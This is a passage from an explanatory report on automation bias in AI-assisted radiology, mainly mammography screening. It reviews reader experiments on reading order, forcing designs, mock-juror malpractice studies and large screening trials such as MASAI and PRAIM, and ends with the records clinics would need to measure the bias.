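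Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials. They add that in trials where the same doctors work with and without AI, a loss of skill could make AI look better than it is. In twenty earlier trials, AI increased adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If AI had lowered unaided detection in those trials by six points, most of that apparent benefit would disappear. But it is not known whether this happened, and *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, describes evidence of learning instead.

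Trainees may face a different problem, since they are still developing the skill and might never acquire it. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) calls this "never-skilling" and recommends that trainees both practise without AI and discuss cases where it was wrong.

### A possible training session

A breast clinic could run a training session with old mammograms whose outcomes are known. For software with the error profile found at UCLA, it could select 40 examinations for practice: eight cancers the software flagged, six it missed, 16 false alarms, and ten cancer-free examinations with no alarm. It could then select another 40 in the same proportions for a test.

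| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A few weeks earlier, readers judge the test cases without the software and learn what kinds of cancer they tend to miss. They do not see the answers for individual cases. | Pathologists wanted to know their own weaknesses, but nobody has tested whether this helps. |
| The trainer shows them a table of natural frequencies for the women screened at the clinic. | Similar figures changed behaviour in the drone experiment but did not detectably improve decisions about the photos. |
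| Readers judge the 40 practice cases with the software and learn the answer after each. | Practice with misses reduced errors of omission among the engineering students tested by Bahner and colleagues. Their experiment involved no clinicians or medical images. |
| The trainer groups the software's errors, such as false alarms on old scars, and gives a rule for each group. | Full lessons worked in one of two experiments with laypeople. Evidence from pathologists is suggestive. |
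| Readers write down the rules, and the trainer corrects them. | Half of the learners tested by Mozannar and colleagues wrote poor rules. Nobody has tested the correction. |
| Readers judge 100 ordinary screening examinations with the software. | Untested. |
| Readers judge the 40 test cases with the software and without feedback. | This measures the result of the training. |
| The clinic schedules reminders and regular reading without the software. | Many pathologists did not mention their rule afterwards. Whether either measure helps is untested. |

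The training includes the 100 ordinary examinations because the practice set greatly exaggerates how often cancer occurs. In that set, one alarm in three is correct, and six of the 16 cases without an alarm show cancer. In the clinic, only about one alarm in 74 is correct, and fewer than one in 1,000 cases without an alarm show cancer. A reader who carried over her expectations from practice might recall far too many women. The ordinary examinations would include about 41 false alarms and probably no cancers, which should make her expectations more realistic.

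In the test, the clinic should count both harmful and helpful switches. Each reader sees only six missed cancers, too few to judge their progress reliably. The clinic could combine results from several readers, preferably testing half of them before training and half after, to separate the effect of the training from the effect of seeing the cases twice.

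## Reading order, records and legal liability

Readers can use what they know about a classifier's errors only if they judge the image for themselves, and whether they do depends partly on when they see the output. It can be on the screen from the start (concurrent reading), or the reader can call it up after examining the image without it (second-reader mode). Many approved products use second-reader mode, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. A stricter version hides the output until the reader has entered an answer, so she can't look early and the system keeps a record of her first opinion.

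### Seeing the output first or second

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared concurrent reading with the strict version. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with each image. The other eight entered a provisional answer for every finding, then revealed the output and could revise their answers. The AI displayed a score for each finding and put a red triangle beside those it scored at 60% or more.

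| | Output from the start | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that radiologists reported | 7% | 8% |
| Findings scored 55% to 59% (no triangle) that radiologists reported | 20% | 25% |
| Findings scored 60% to 65% (triangle) that radiologists reported | 48% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |

Crossing the threshold raised the share of findings that radiologists reported by 28 percentage points when they saw the output from the start, and by 15 points when they answered before seeing it. The second group rarely revised their answers, so most of the 15 points must come from the findings themselves. The 13-point difference is a better estimate of how much seeing the triangle from the start increased reporting. That increase was concentrated among findings that do not need urgent care. The two groups reported almost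 the same share of flagged critical findings (67% and 65%).

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers afterwards. In 47 of these cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, which raised the share of flagged findings they reported from about 61% to 65%. If the other group would have reported the same share without the AI, seeing its output from the start raised that share by more than twice as much.

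Resisting the AI had a drawback, because the AI was more accurate (94%) than either group. On findings where experts usually agree, radiologists who answered first were right more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance. Those who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, although a disagreement is a good reason to ask for one.

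The reading order made almost no difference to unflagged findings. But most of these were plainly absent, so the experiment was unlikely to show whether answering first prevents misses.

Answering before they saw the software's output did little to protect the six breast radiologists in the Milan experiment. According to AuntMinnieEurope, they followed a wrong output in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first, and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong output in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they answered first. The second figure probably understates the problem, because it could only include cases the radiologists had initially got right. Both rates fell to about 17% when the software added heat maps, but that session came last, so practice may have helped.

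The two experiments may disagree because the wrong outputs in Milan differed from the software's original output by only one BI-RADS category. A reader can move one category without feeling that she has changed her mind, whereas the veterinary radiologists had to reverse a yes-or-no answer. The Milan team still recommends that readers first interpret the image unaided and record their answer. Its results support the record, which makes harmful switches visible, more than they support the idea that reading first prevents them.

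Answering first also can't help when the reader and the software make the same mistake, because the output then confirms the error. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells, and their final estimates were closer to the AI's when their first estimates had been close to it. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, but the same pattern could appear even if the experts ignored the AI. An expert who answers 40% both times ends two points from an AI estimate of 42% and 20 points from one of 60%.

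### Forcing people to think

Having to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that interrupts quick acceptance of advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an early test of such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing them.

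| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On pictures the AI got wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to its suggestions, but participants still did much worse than people without AI. Average accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must also have led participants to reject some correct suggestions. Judging from the averages, accuracy on pictures the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three designs did not differ detectably, so there is no sign that answering first works better than a delay.

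Buçinca and colleagues report that participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, but the dislike was mild, at least over a dozen pictures. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while the differences in liking and trust could be due to chance. A radiologist who has to click through the same step hundreds of times a week may dislike it more. The veterinary radiologists who answered first also rated the AI as less useful.

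Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu gave 96 physicians in China ten written cases. The physicians answered first, then saw advice from a language model and could revise their answers. One group was reminded of its responsibility when its answer differed from the AI's. Its final accuracy was 72%, compared with 59% for a control group. The reminded physicians also changed their answers more often, so the reminder may have helped them accept good advice more than it helped them resist bad advice. Each group had only 24 physicians.

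Such reminders would be frequent in breast screening if the software used a low threshold. The software flags about 42% of examinations at the lower UCLA threshold, and radiologists recall about 7%, so the two would differ on at least 35%. Liu and Wu themselves warn that users may tire of the reminders.

### The cost in reading time

A second look should take extra time, but the studies measure it poorly. In the veterinary experiment, the radiologists who answered first did not take detectably longer than the others. The two groups' median times per image were 13 seconds apart, and their averages were almost identical at about 190 seconds. The slowest radiologist took about six times as long as the fastest, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

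Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians who diagnosed cases with a language model in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The preprint gives an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it gave a second opinion, a difference that could be due to chance. Six clinicians in the second-opinion group had not followed the instructions. Without them, that group's average was 723 seconds and the difference was statistically significant, though excluding them makes the groups less comparable. Their behaviour suggests that a clinic that wants people to read first should have the software hide the output until they have done so.

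*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that compared reading lung CT scans with and without AI. Second-reader software added 78 seconds per scan (95% confidence interval −58 to 213), and concurrent software saved 11 seconds (−476 to 499). Both intervals are consistent with either faster or slower reading.

Small delays matter in screening because readings are short. Ten extra seconds per mammogram would add about 14 hours of work a year for a reader with 5,000 annual examinations. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with the invented classifier, advises each practice to weigh this extra time against a lower legal risk.

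### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

A radiologist who overrules a correct AI alert leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice cases. In one case the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had caught the problem, and whether jurors learned the AI's error rate. The table shows how often jurors sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case. The figures for cases without AI, and for cases where jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

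| | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that its false omission rate was 1% | about 33% |
| AI caught the bleed | 72.9% |
| AI caught it, and jurors learned that its false discovery rate was 50% | 48.8% |

Overruling a correct AI alarm raised the share of participants who blamed the radiologist by about 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. When the AI also missed the abnormality, that share fell by about six points compared with using no AI, which could be due to chance. In the cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the plaintiff when the AI had caught the tumour, according to *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios report on this experiment and its follow-up.

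Knowing the error rate removed the penalty for overruling the AI in the bleed case. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise think of AI as "magic". But the jurors may have overcorrected. A false discovery rate of 50% means that half of the flagged patients really are bleeding, which is a strong reason to look again, but some jurors may have taken it to mean that the AI was no better than a coin toss.

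### Credit for a second reading

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports the follow-up, which had 282 participants and used the same brain bleed, again caught by the AI. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's output, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff. When the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did, close to the 56% in the earlier experiment when the radiologist had no AI.

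The second radiologist in the experiment formed an opinion before seeing the output and also looked at the scan twice, so jurors may have rewarded either the independence or the effort. Laypeople do seem to value independence. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants said without being asked that they preferred physicians to form a view before receiving AI support. But jurors' approval of a workflow is no evidence that it catches more disease, and the radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times.

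A record of the first reading could also hurt the radiologist. Suppose she writes "suspicious", sees that the software has flagged nothing, changes her report to "normal", and the patient turns out to have cancer. The record would show that she changed a correct reading to a wrong one. Neither juror experiment included this situation, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality too. Clinics need such records to measure automation bias, so fear of creating evidence could make the bias harder to study.

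### How much the vignettes can tell us

The participants read a short description of a case. They did not hear expert witnesses, see the scan or discuss the case with other jurors, so a 72.9% share of individuals does not mean a 72.9% chance of losing in court. Discussion could magnify the differences. A randomly drawn jury of 12 will begin with a majority for the plaintiff 39% of the time if 50.0% of people favour the plaintiff, and 92% of the time if 72.9% do. However, a defence lawyer would probably bring up the AI's false alarms, and Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice cases settle out of court. Bettelheim reports that there are few legal precedents, so real verdicts can't yet resolve the question.

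People other than American laypeople also penalize doctors for disagreeing with AI. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In Germany, court-appointed medical experts strongly influence malpractice rulings. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor followed or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

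Grouping the ratings by the dose the patient received separates the effect of the AI from that of departing from standard care:

| | Standard dose: AI agreed, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose: AI agreed, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45, 5.03 | 5.16, 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24, 4.94 | 4.80, 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03, 5.79 | 6.07, 5.31 |

Every group gave lower ratings to a doctor who had gone against the AI, although the differences could be due to chance when German adults rated a doctor who gave a nonstandard dose and when German physicians rated one who gave a standard dose. The US results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenarios. But the experiment covered only one treatment decision and used no images. The physicians who took part worked at university hospitals and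 may not resemble the experts whom courts appoint.

### Defensive agreement

Defensive agreement means following an output to avoid blame, even against one's own judgement. The juror experiments show a reason for it but did not test whether clinicians do it, and the evidence that they do is thin. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists followed wrong outputs only slightly more often when they expected the AI's result to stay on file. Liu and Wu told one group of physicians that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. The group with full responsibility agreed with the AI less often, which suggests that responsibility can also make people more independent. But neither group faced a real patient or lawsuit.

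Even a radiologist who took the jurors' answers at face value would have reason to change her behaviour only a little. Suppose she considers a miss 50 times as bad as a needless recall, and half of that weight is her own legal risk. Without AI, she should recall a woman whose chance of cancer is above about 2.0%. If her legal risk rises and falls with the jurors' percentages for the bleed case, that threshold drops to 1.7% when the AI raises an alarm and rises to 2.1% when it doesn't. Fear of a lawsuit could shift her threshold further, and overruling an alarm may also make a patient more likely to sue, which the vignettes did not measure.

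The shift is larger after an alarm, so defensive agreement should raise false alarms more than misses. A sensitive classifier adds to the imbalance because it raises so many alarms. At the lower UCLA threshold, for every 10,000 women, the software raises 4,115 false alarms and misses four cancers. If legal worries led readers to accept one more false alarm in every 100, they would recall 41 more healthy women. If the same worries made readers trust the software more when it raised no alarm, they could miss at most four more cancers. Accepting more alarms would also catch some cancers that readers would otherwise have dismissed. The juror experiments tested only missed diagnoses, so they can't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm and ordered a harmful biopsy.

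Disclosing error rates in court could reverse the incentive. In the bleed case, a radiologist who overruled a correct alarm fared no worse than one without AI once jurors knew the false discovery rate. A radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed fared much better once jurors knew the false omission rate (about 33% against 56%). Radiologists who expected jurors to hear both rates would have little legal reason to accept doubtful alarms, but some legal reason to trust the AI when it flagged nothing, which could lead to more misses.

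Changes in the law could also make clinicians more or less likely to defer to AI. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for legislation to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If such a law covered only harm from wrong outputs, it would protect a radiologist who followed a false "normal" but not one who overruled a correct alarm, so agreeing with the software would become legally safer whether or not its output was right.

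## How far the experiments predict results in clinics

The main objection to the reader studies is that their conditions differ from those in clinics. Their case sets contain far more disease and wrong AI outputs than ordinary practice does. Several experiments used a simulated AI, and wrong answers did not harm patients. Any of these differences could make automation bias look larger or smaller than it is in clinics.

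### When half the women have cancer

Hanen Al-Bazzaz and colleagues examined the effect of high cancer prevalence in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, using 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half of them from women who turned out to have cancer within two years. In the ordinary screening populations that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, between 0.64% and 1.22% of women had cancer.

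Three radiologists, who did not know the proportion, read the set without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's software. Two of them read each examination and discussed it if either had flagged it. At the software's threshold of 40 out of 100, its specificity matched that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The researchers also had the original decisions of the screening programme's own radiologists on the same images. The last two rows of the table follow from the published counts.

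| | Original screening | Study, no AI | Study, with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61% | 81% | 75% | 69% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% | 96% |
| Decision criterion (c) | 0.93 | −0.22 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| d′ | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

Without AI, the study's radiologists recalled a third of the healthy women, whereas the original radiologists had recalled fewer than 2% of them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became more willing to recall women, which is the prevalence effect in reverse. An ideal reader would also have become more willing to recall them.

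But the two groups differed in more than prevalence. The original radiologists knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the woman had reported, and their mistakes affected real women. Being readier to recall women does not by itself lower d′, so the drop from 2.4 to 1.3 must have other causes, probably including the missing information. The comparison also overstates the original radiologists' accuracy, because it includes every cancer they caught but only the missed cancers that came to light within two years.

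With AI, the sensitivity and specificity of the radiologists in the study moved towards the software's. Their sensitivity fell because it had started higher than the software's. The original radiologists had a lower sensitivity than the software (61% against 69%), so the same shift would have raised their sensitivity and slightly lowered their specificity. An enriched reader study can therefore get even the direction of the average effect wrong.

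With AI, the radiologists caught 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had recalled. They mostly changed their minds about weak findings. When they had rated an examination 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, the first reader removed the flag in 30% of cases and the second reader in 48%, but they rarely did so at a rating of 4 or 5. With AI, they found 15 fewer invasive cancers of up to 15 millimetres and six fewer larger ones.

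Borderline judgements are also the most likely to change on a second look, even without AI, so the software may not have caused all of these losses. A radiologist in ordinary screening, who recalls patients much less readily, might have missed some of the 39 cancers anyway.

Researchers sometimes try to correct for enrichment by giving each cancer less weight, so that the totals match a population in which cancer is rare. Weighting can't undo the way readers responded to the enriched mix of cases. When Sossavi and colleagues weighted their results to a prevalence of 0.6%, the estimated recall rates were still 17% to 21%, compared with under 4% in the German screening study described below.

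### How often the classifier is wrong

A simple formula shows how much the number of wrong outputs matters. Suppose the classifier is wrong on a share w of cases. Readers make a harmful switch on a share h of those cases and a helpful switch on a share b of the rest. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − w) × b − w × h

Take h = 30% and b = 2%. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of cases, readers gain 0.4 percentage points. If it is wrong on 10%, they lose 1.2 points. They break even when w equals b ÷ (b + h), which is 6.25% here. (The formula leaves out readers who slip despite a correct output or improve despite a wrong one.)

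In the Taib experiment, the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, or 47%. With the same h and b, readers would lose 13 points on such a set. Overall accuracy in an enriched experiment depends heavily on how many errors the researchers chose to include. h and b are more useful to a clinic, which can combine them with its own software's error rate.

Even h and b may differ between the laboratory and the clinic. Readers who see many wrong outputs may learn to distrust the software, which would make h smaller in the laboratory. Readers who see a wrong output in every second case may also guess that the researchers are testing them.

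### Separate sums for diseased and healthy cases

The total number of correct decisions can rise even when radiologists catch fewer cancers, if they correctly clear enough additional healthy women. In the Al-Bazzaz study, AI raised the number of correct decisions from 562 to 610 out of 758, but the radiologists caught 23 fewer cancers. The software was wrong on 31% of the women with cancer but only 4% of the healthy women.

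Among the women with cancer, suppose that all 39 losses fell on cancers the software had missed and all 16 gains on cancers it had flagged. Then h was 33% and b was 6%, and

change in sensitivity = 0.69 × 0.06 − 0.31 × 0.33 = −0.06

Specificity rose by 19 points. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, these changes would mean nearly four more missed cancers and about 1,860 fewer needless recalls. Overall accuracy would rise by almost 19 points, because nearly all the women are healthy.

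No screening programme could prevent that many needless recalls. The original radiologists had recalled only 1.6% of the healthy women, so there were at most about 160 needless recalls per 10,000 women to prevent. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a needless recall, preventing all 160 would not quite make up for the extra missed cancers. The possible benefit was much larger in the laboratory because the readers there recalled so many healthy women to begin with.

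The objection about wrong outputs also changes when missed cancers and false alarms are counted separately. At the lower UCLA threshold, the software was wrong on 41% of all examinations, almost as often as in the Taib set, but nearly all of those errors were false alarms. Among women with cancer, the software in the Taib set missed 35%, while Google's software missed 46% in Kelly and colleagues' British screening data. So although cancer was more common in the Taib set than readers would find in practice, the software's miss rate there was not necessarily too high.

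The realistic miss rate varies widely with the threshold and the length of follow-up. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months, so many of the cancers that the software missed were probably invisible to any reader at the time of the mammogram. At the lower UCLA threshold, with one year of follow-up, the software missed 6% of cancers.

In the Taib experiment, missing marks lowered sensitivity by 32 points on the cancers that the software missed. If a clinic's readers reacted the same way, their total sensitivity would fall by about 11 points with software that misses 35% of cancers, and by about two points with software that misses 6%. The marks on the other cancers might easily make up for a two-point loss.

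### Invented AI and harmless mistakes

Automation bias does not depend on an invented classifier, since the Taib and Alberdi experiments found signs of it with commercial products.

Invented errors could still mislead people more than real ones, because researchers can place them on cases that real software would rarely get wrong. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, the cancers that the invented outputs labelled normal were easy to see. A real classifier is more likely to miss faint tumours, which readers may also miss on their own, so its errors should cause fewer additional misses. Yet the share of cancers missed rose by similar amounts in both experiments, by 30 percentage points with Bernstein's invented outputs and 32 with Taib's real ones. The comparison is rough because the tasks and readers differed, but it gives no sign that the invented outputs exaggerated the problem.

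The effect of the lack of consequences is harder to assess, because no experiment described here compared the same readers with and without real patients. A needless recall has no consequences in a laboratory, which probably contributed to the very high recall rates in the enriched studies, along with the high prevalence. Readers might also check an AI's output more carefully when a patient depends on them, or less carefully when they have many cases to finish.

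### Four chest X-ray tools on consecutive patients

A study from the Technical University of Munich avoided two of these problems by using commercial software and consecutive patients. Lemke and colleagues published the results in 2026, and EMJ summarises them in *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the chest X-rays of 1,200 patients five times, once without AI and once with each of four products. They waited at least two weeks between sessions and saw the cases in random order.

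Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, saving 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four became more confident. No product consistently improved accuracy. In several pairings of radiologist and product, accuracy fell for nodules (small round spots) and for fluid around the lungs because the radiologist reported more false positives. With certain products, some radiologists also asked for a senior colleague's opinion less often, which removes one chance to catch an error.

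Automation bias would produce faster and more confident reading without better accuracy, but other explanations are possible. The researchers had 100 comparisons, 20 pairings for each of five kinds of finding, and a few would probably look significant by chance. They judged most answers against the original clinical reports, with CT scans where available. If a product marked a small nodule that the original radiologist had missed, a reader who correctly accepted it could have been scored as giving a false positive.

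The study nevertheless weakens the idea that automation bias occurs only with artificial case sets. It does not answer the objection that readings in experiments have no consequences for patients, since each patient's images were read 25 times and most of those readings can't have affected anyone's care.

### The large screening studies

Three large studies in breast screening tested AI on real patients, with real consequences. Each used it differently.

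| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) | ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 | 55,581 |
| Who was compared | Two randomised groups | Groups formed by radiologists' choices | The same women under different reading schemes |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.4, 5.0 | 6.7, 5.7 | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Women recalled, with AI and without | 2.2%, 2.0% (interim result) | 3.7%, 3.8% | 4% fewer recalls with AI |
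| Interval cancers per 1,000, with AI and without | 1.55, 1.76 | Left to later follow-up | Not included |

In MASAI, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination, and it marked suspicious regions for them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Sánchez gives the recall rates for the first 80,033 women and says that 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive.

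Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate of interval cancers, the best available sign of cancers missed at screening, was 0.88 times as high with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse, but the confidence interval ranges from about a third fewer interval cancers to almost a fifth more. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

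Part of the rise in sensitivity comes from how researchers calculate it. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed the same, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Some of those extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms.

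*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD read the images without seeing the AI's results. The researchers could then compare what various combinations of readers would have found in the same women. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 261 of the 269 cancers detected at screening, and two radiologists found 250. Automation bias could affect only the later discussion of flagged cases, not the first readings. The good result therefore supports keeping readers independent, but it is not evidence about what happens when radiologists can see the AI's marks as they read.

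### A closer look at the German study

PRAIM offers more direct evidence about how readers respond. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes software with two functions and two thresholds. It tagged the safest-looking examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before anyone opened them. If the radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations normal, the software then showed an alert with a location, called the safety net.

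The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. As a result, 541 women were recalled for tests, and 204 of them had cancer. These 204 detections are close to helpful switches, because the radiologist had just judged each examination normal. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but a second radiologist also read each examination and might have caught some of them. The other 337 recalls were needless. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer.

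The "normal" tags, by contrast, could encourage radiologists to overlook cancers. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that such tags may "exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations. In the control group, radiologists working without the AI viewer found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the software had also classed as normal. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36, or 16 more than they did.

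We would expect a gap like that if radiologists trusted the AI too much when it flagged nothing, but the evidence is weak. The gap could just about be due to chance. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI viewer, sometimes after seeing the tag in the worklist, so the two sets of examinations may have differed. And they recalled slightly more of the tagged women, 1.2% against 1.1%, when they should have recalled fewer if they had stopped looking properly.

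Even if the tags led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net helped them find many more. PRAIM's result can therefore be good on average even if there was some automation bias.

The same selection by radiologists makes the overall comparison less certain than a randomised one. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and a recall rate of 4.4%, compared with 6.0 and 3.8% in the other group. The figures in the table come from a statistical model that corrects for which radiologists read the images and whether the software had tagged them. Several other ways of adjusting gave similar results, but the apparent reduction in recalls depends on the correction.

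### Why a good average leaves room for the bias

In MASAI, the cancers that AI helped detect could mask others missed because of automation bias. There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. This difference would be the same whether the AI prevented 11 interval cancers and automation bias caused none, or the AI prevented 31 and automation bias caused 20.

The MASAI trial limits how large the harm could be. In the Al-Bazzaz set, radiologists with AI lost about one cancer in ten. The same rate of loss in MASAI would be about 0.8 per 1,000 women, or half of the interval cancers in the AI group. Some interval cancers are invisible at screening, so a loss this large is unlikely unless many of the missed cancers caused no symptoms before the next screening.

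The average result matters most to a health service deciding whether to buy the software. A programme that finds one more cancer per 1,000 women without more interval cancers is doing better, even if its readers sometimes follow a wrong output. Reducing the bias could still help that programme find more cancers with the same software. The bias could also get worse without warning after an update, or once radiologists have used the software for years. Radiologists in PRAIM were still learning to use the system during data collection, and Eisemann and colleagues expect that the radiologists' behaviour may change.

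### What a clinic would have to log

Most clinics could not detect automation bias from their ordinary records, which contain the final report but not what the reader thought before seeing the AI's output. To measure it, a clinic would need to record that initial judgment for each examination.

| Record | Why the clinic needs it |
|---|---|
| Software version, threshold and mammography machine | A change in any of them can change the error profile. |
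| Score and location of every region, including those below the threshold | Without it, nobody can later tell a miss from a correct mark, or find near misses. |
| What appeared on the screen, and when | An output that the reader never saw cannot have influenced her. |
| The reader's opinion and marked location before the output appeared | This makes harmful and helpful switches visible. |
| The final opinion, and whether the reader accepted each alert | Rejected alerts are needed to measure under-trust. |
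| Reading time, with and without AI | A fall on unmarked images may be an early sign of less careful searching. |
| Test results, interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening | They show who was right, sometimes years later. |

PRAIM's safety net recorded much of this automatically, because it activated only after the radiologist had made a judgement. The "normal" tags were visible from the start, so there is no such record for them. PRAIM also could not measure reading times in the control group, so nobody knows how fast the same radiologists would have read those examinations without the tags.

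To save time, a clinic could ask readers for a first opinion on only a random sample of examinations. But readers who have committed to an answer may behave differently from readers who see the marks at once. To study the ordinary way of working, the clinic could run the software on every examination and hide its output on a random few. Readers' decisions on those examinations would show what they do without help when the software produces the same kinds of output. PRAIM was arranged almost this way, but radiologists chose whether to see the output. Hiding the output could delay diagnosis for some women if the software is beneficial, so the clinic might show it after the first reading or rely on a second reader for safety.

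A clinic could quickly collect enough false alarms to study, but not enough misses. In the 5,000 examinations one reader does in a year, the software would miss only about two cancers at the lower UCLA threshold and eight at the higher one. Collecting 50 misses would take one reader about 28 years at the lower threshold, or six to seven years at the higher one. Even then, if readers made harmful switches on 30% of those 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 43%.

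Al-Bazzaz and colleagues recommend monitoring each radiologist as well as the whole group. A single clinic cannot monitor how each radiologist responds to the AI's misses from routine work alone. It would have to pool its records with other clinics, or add old cancer cases with known outcomes to its readers' lists, which brings back some of the problems of an enriched set.

The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that recruitment has begun for EDITH, a British trial that will invite nearly 700,000 women. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million programme will run for three years. If the researchers record readers' opinions before showing them the AI's output, or randomly choose who sees it, they could estimate how many cancers readers miss by following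 the AI and how many they find by following it.
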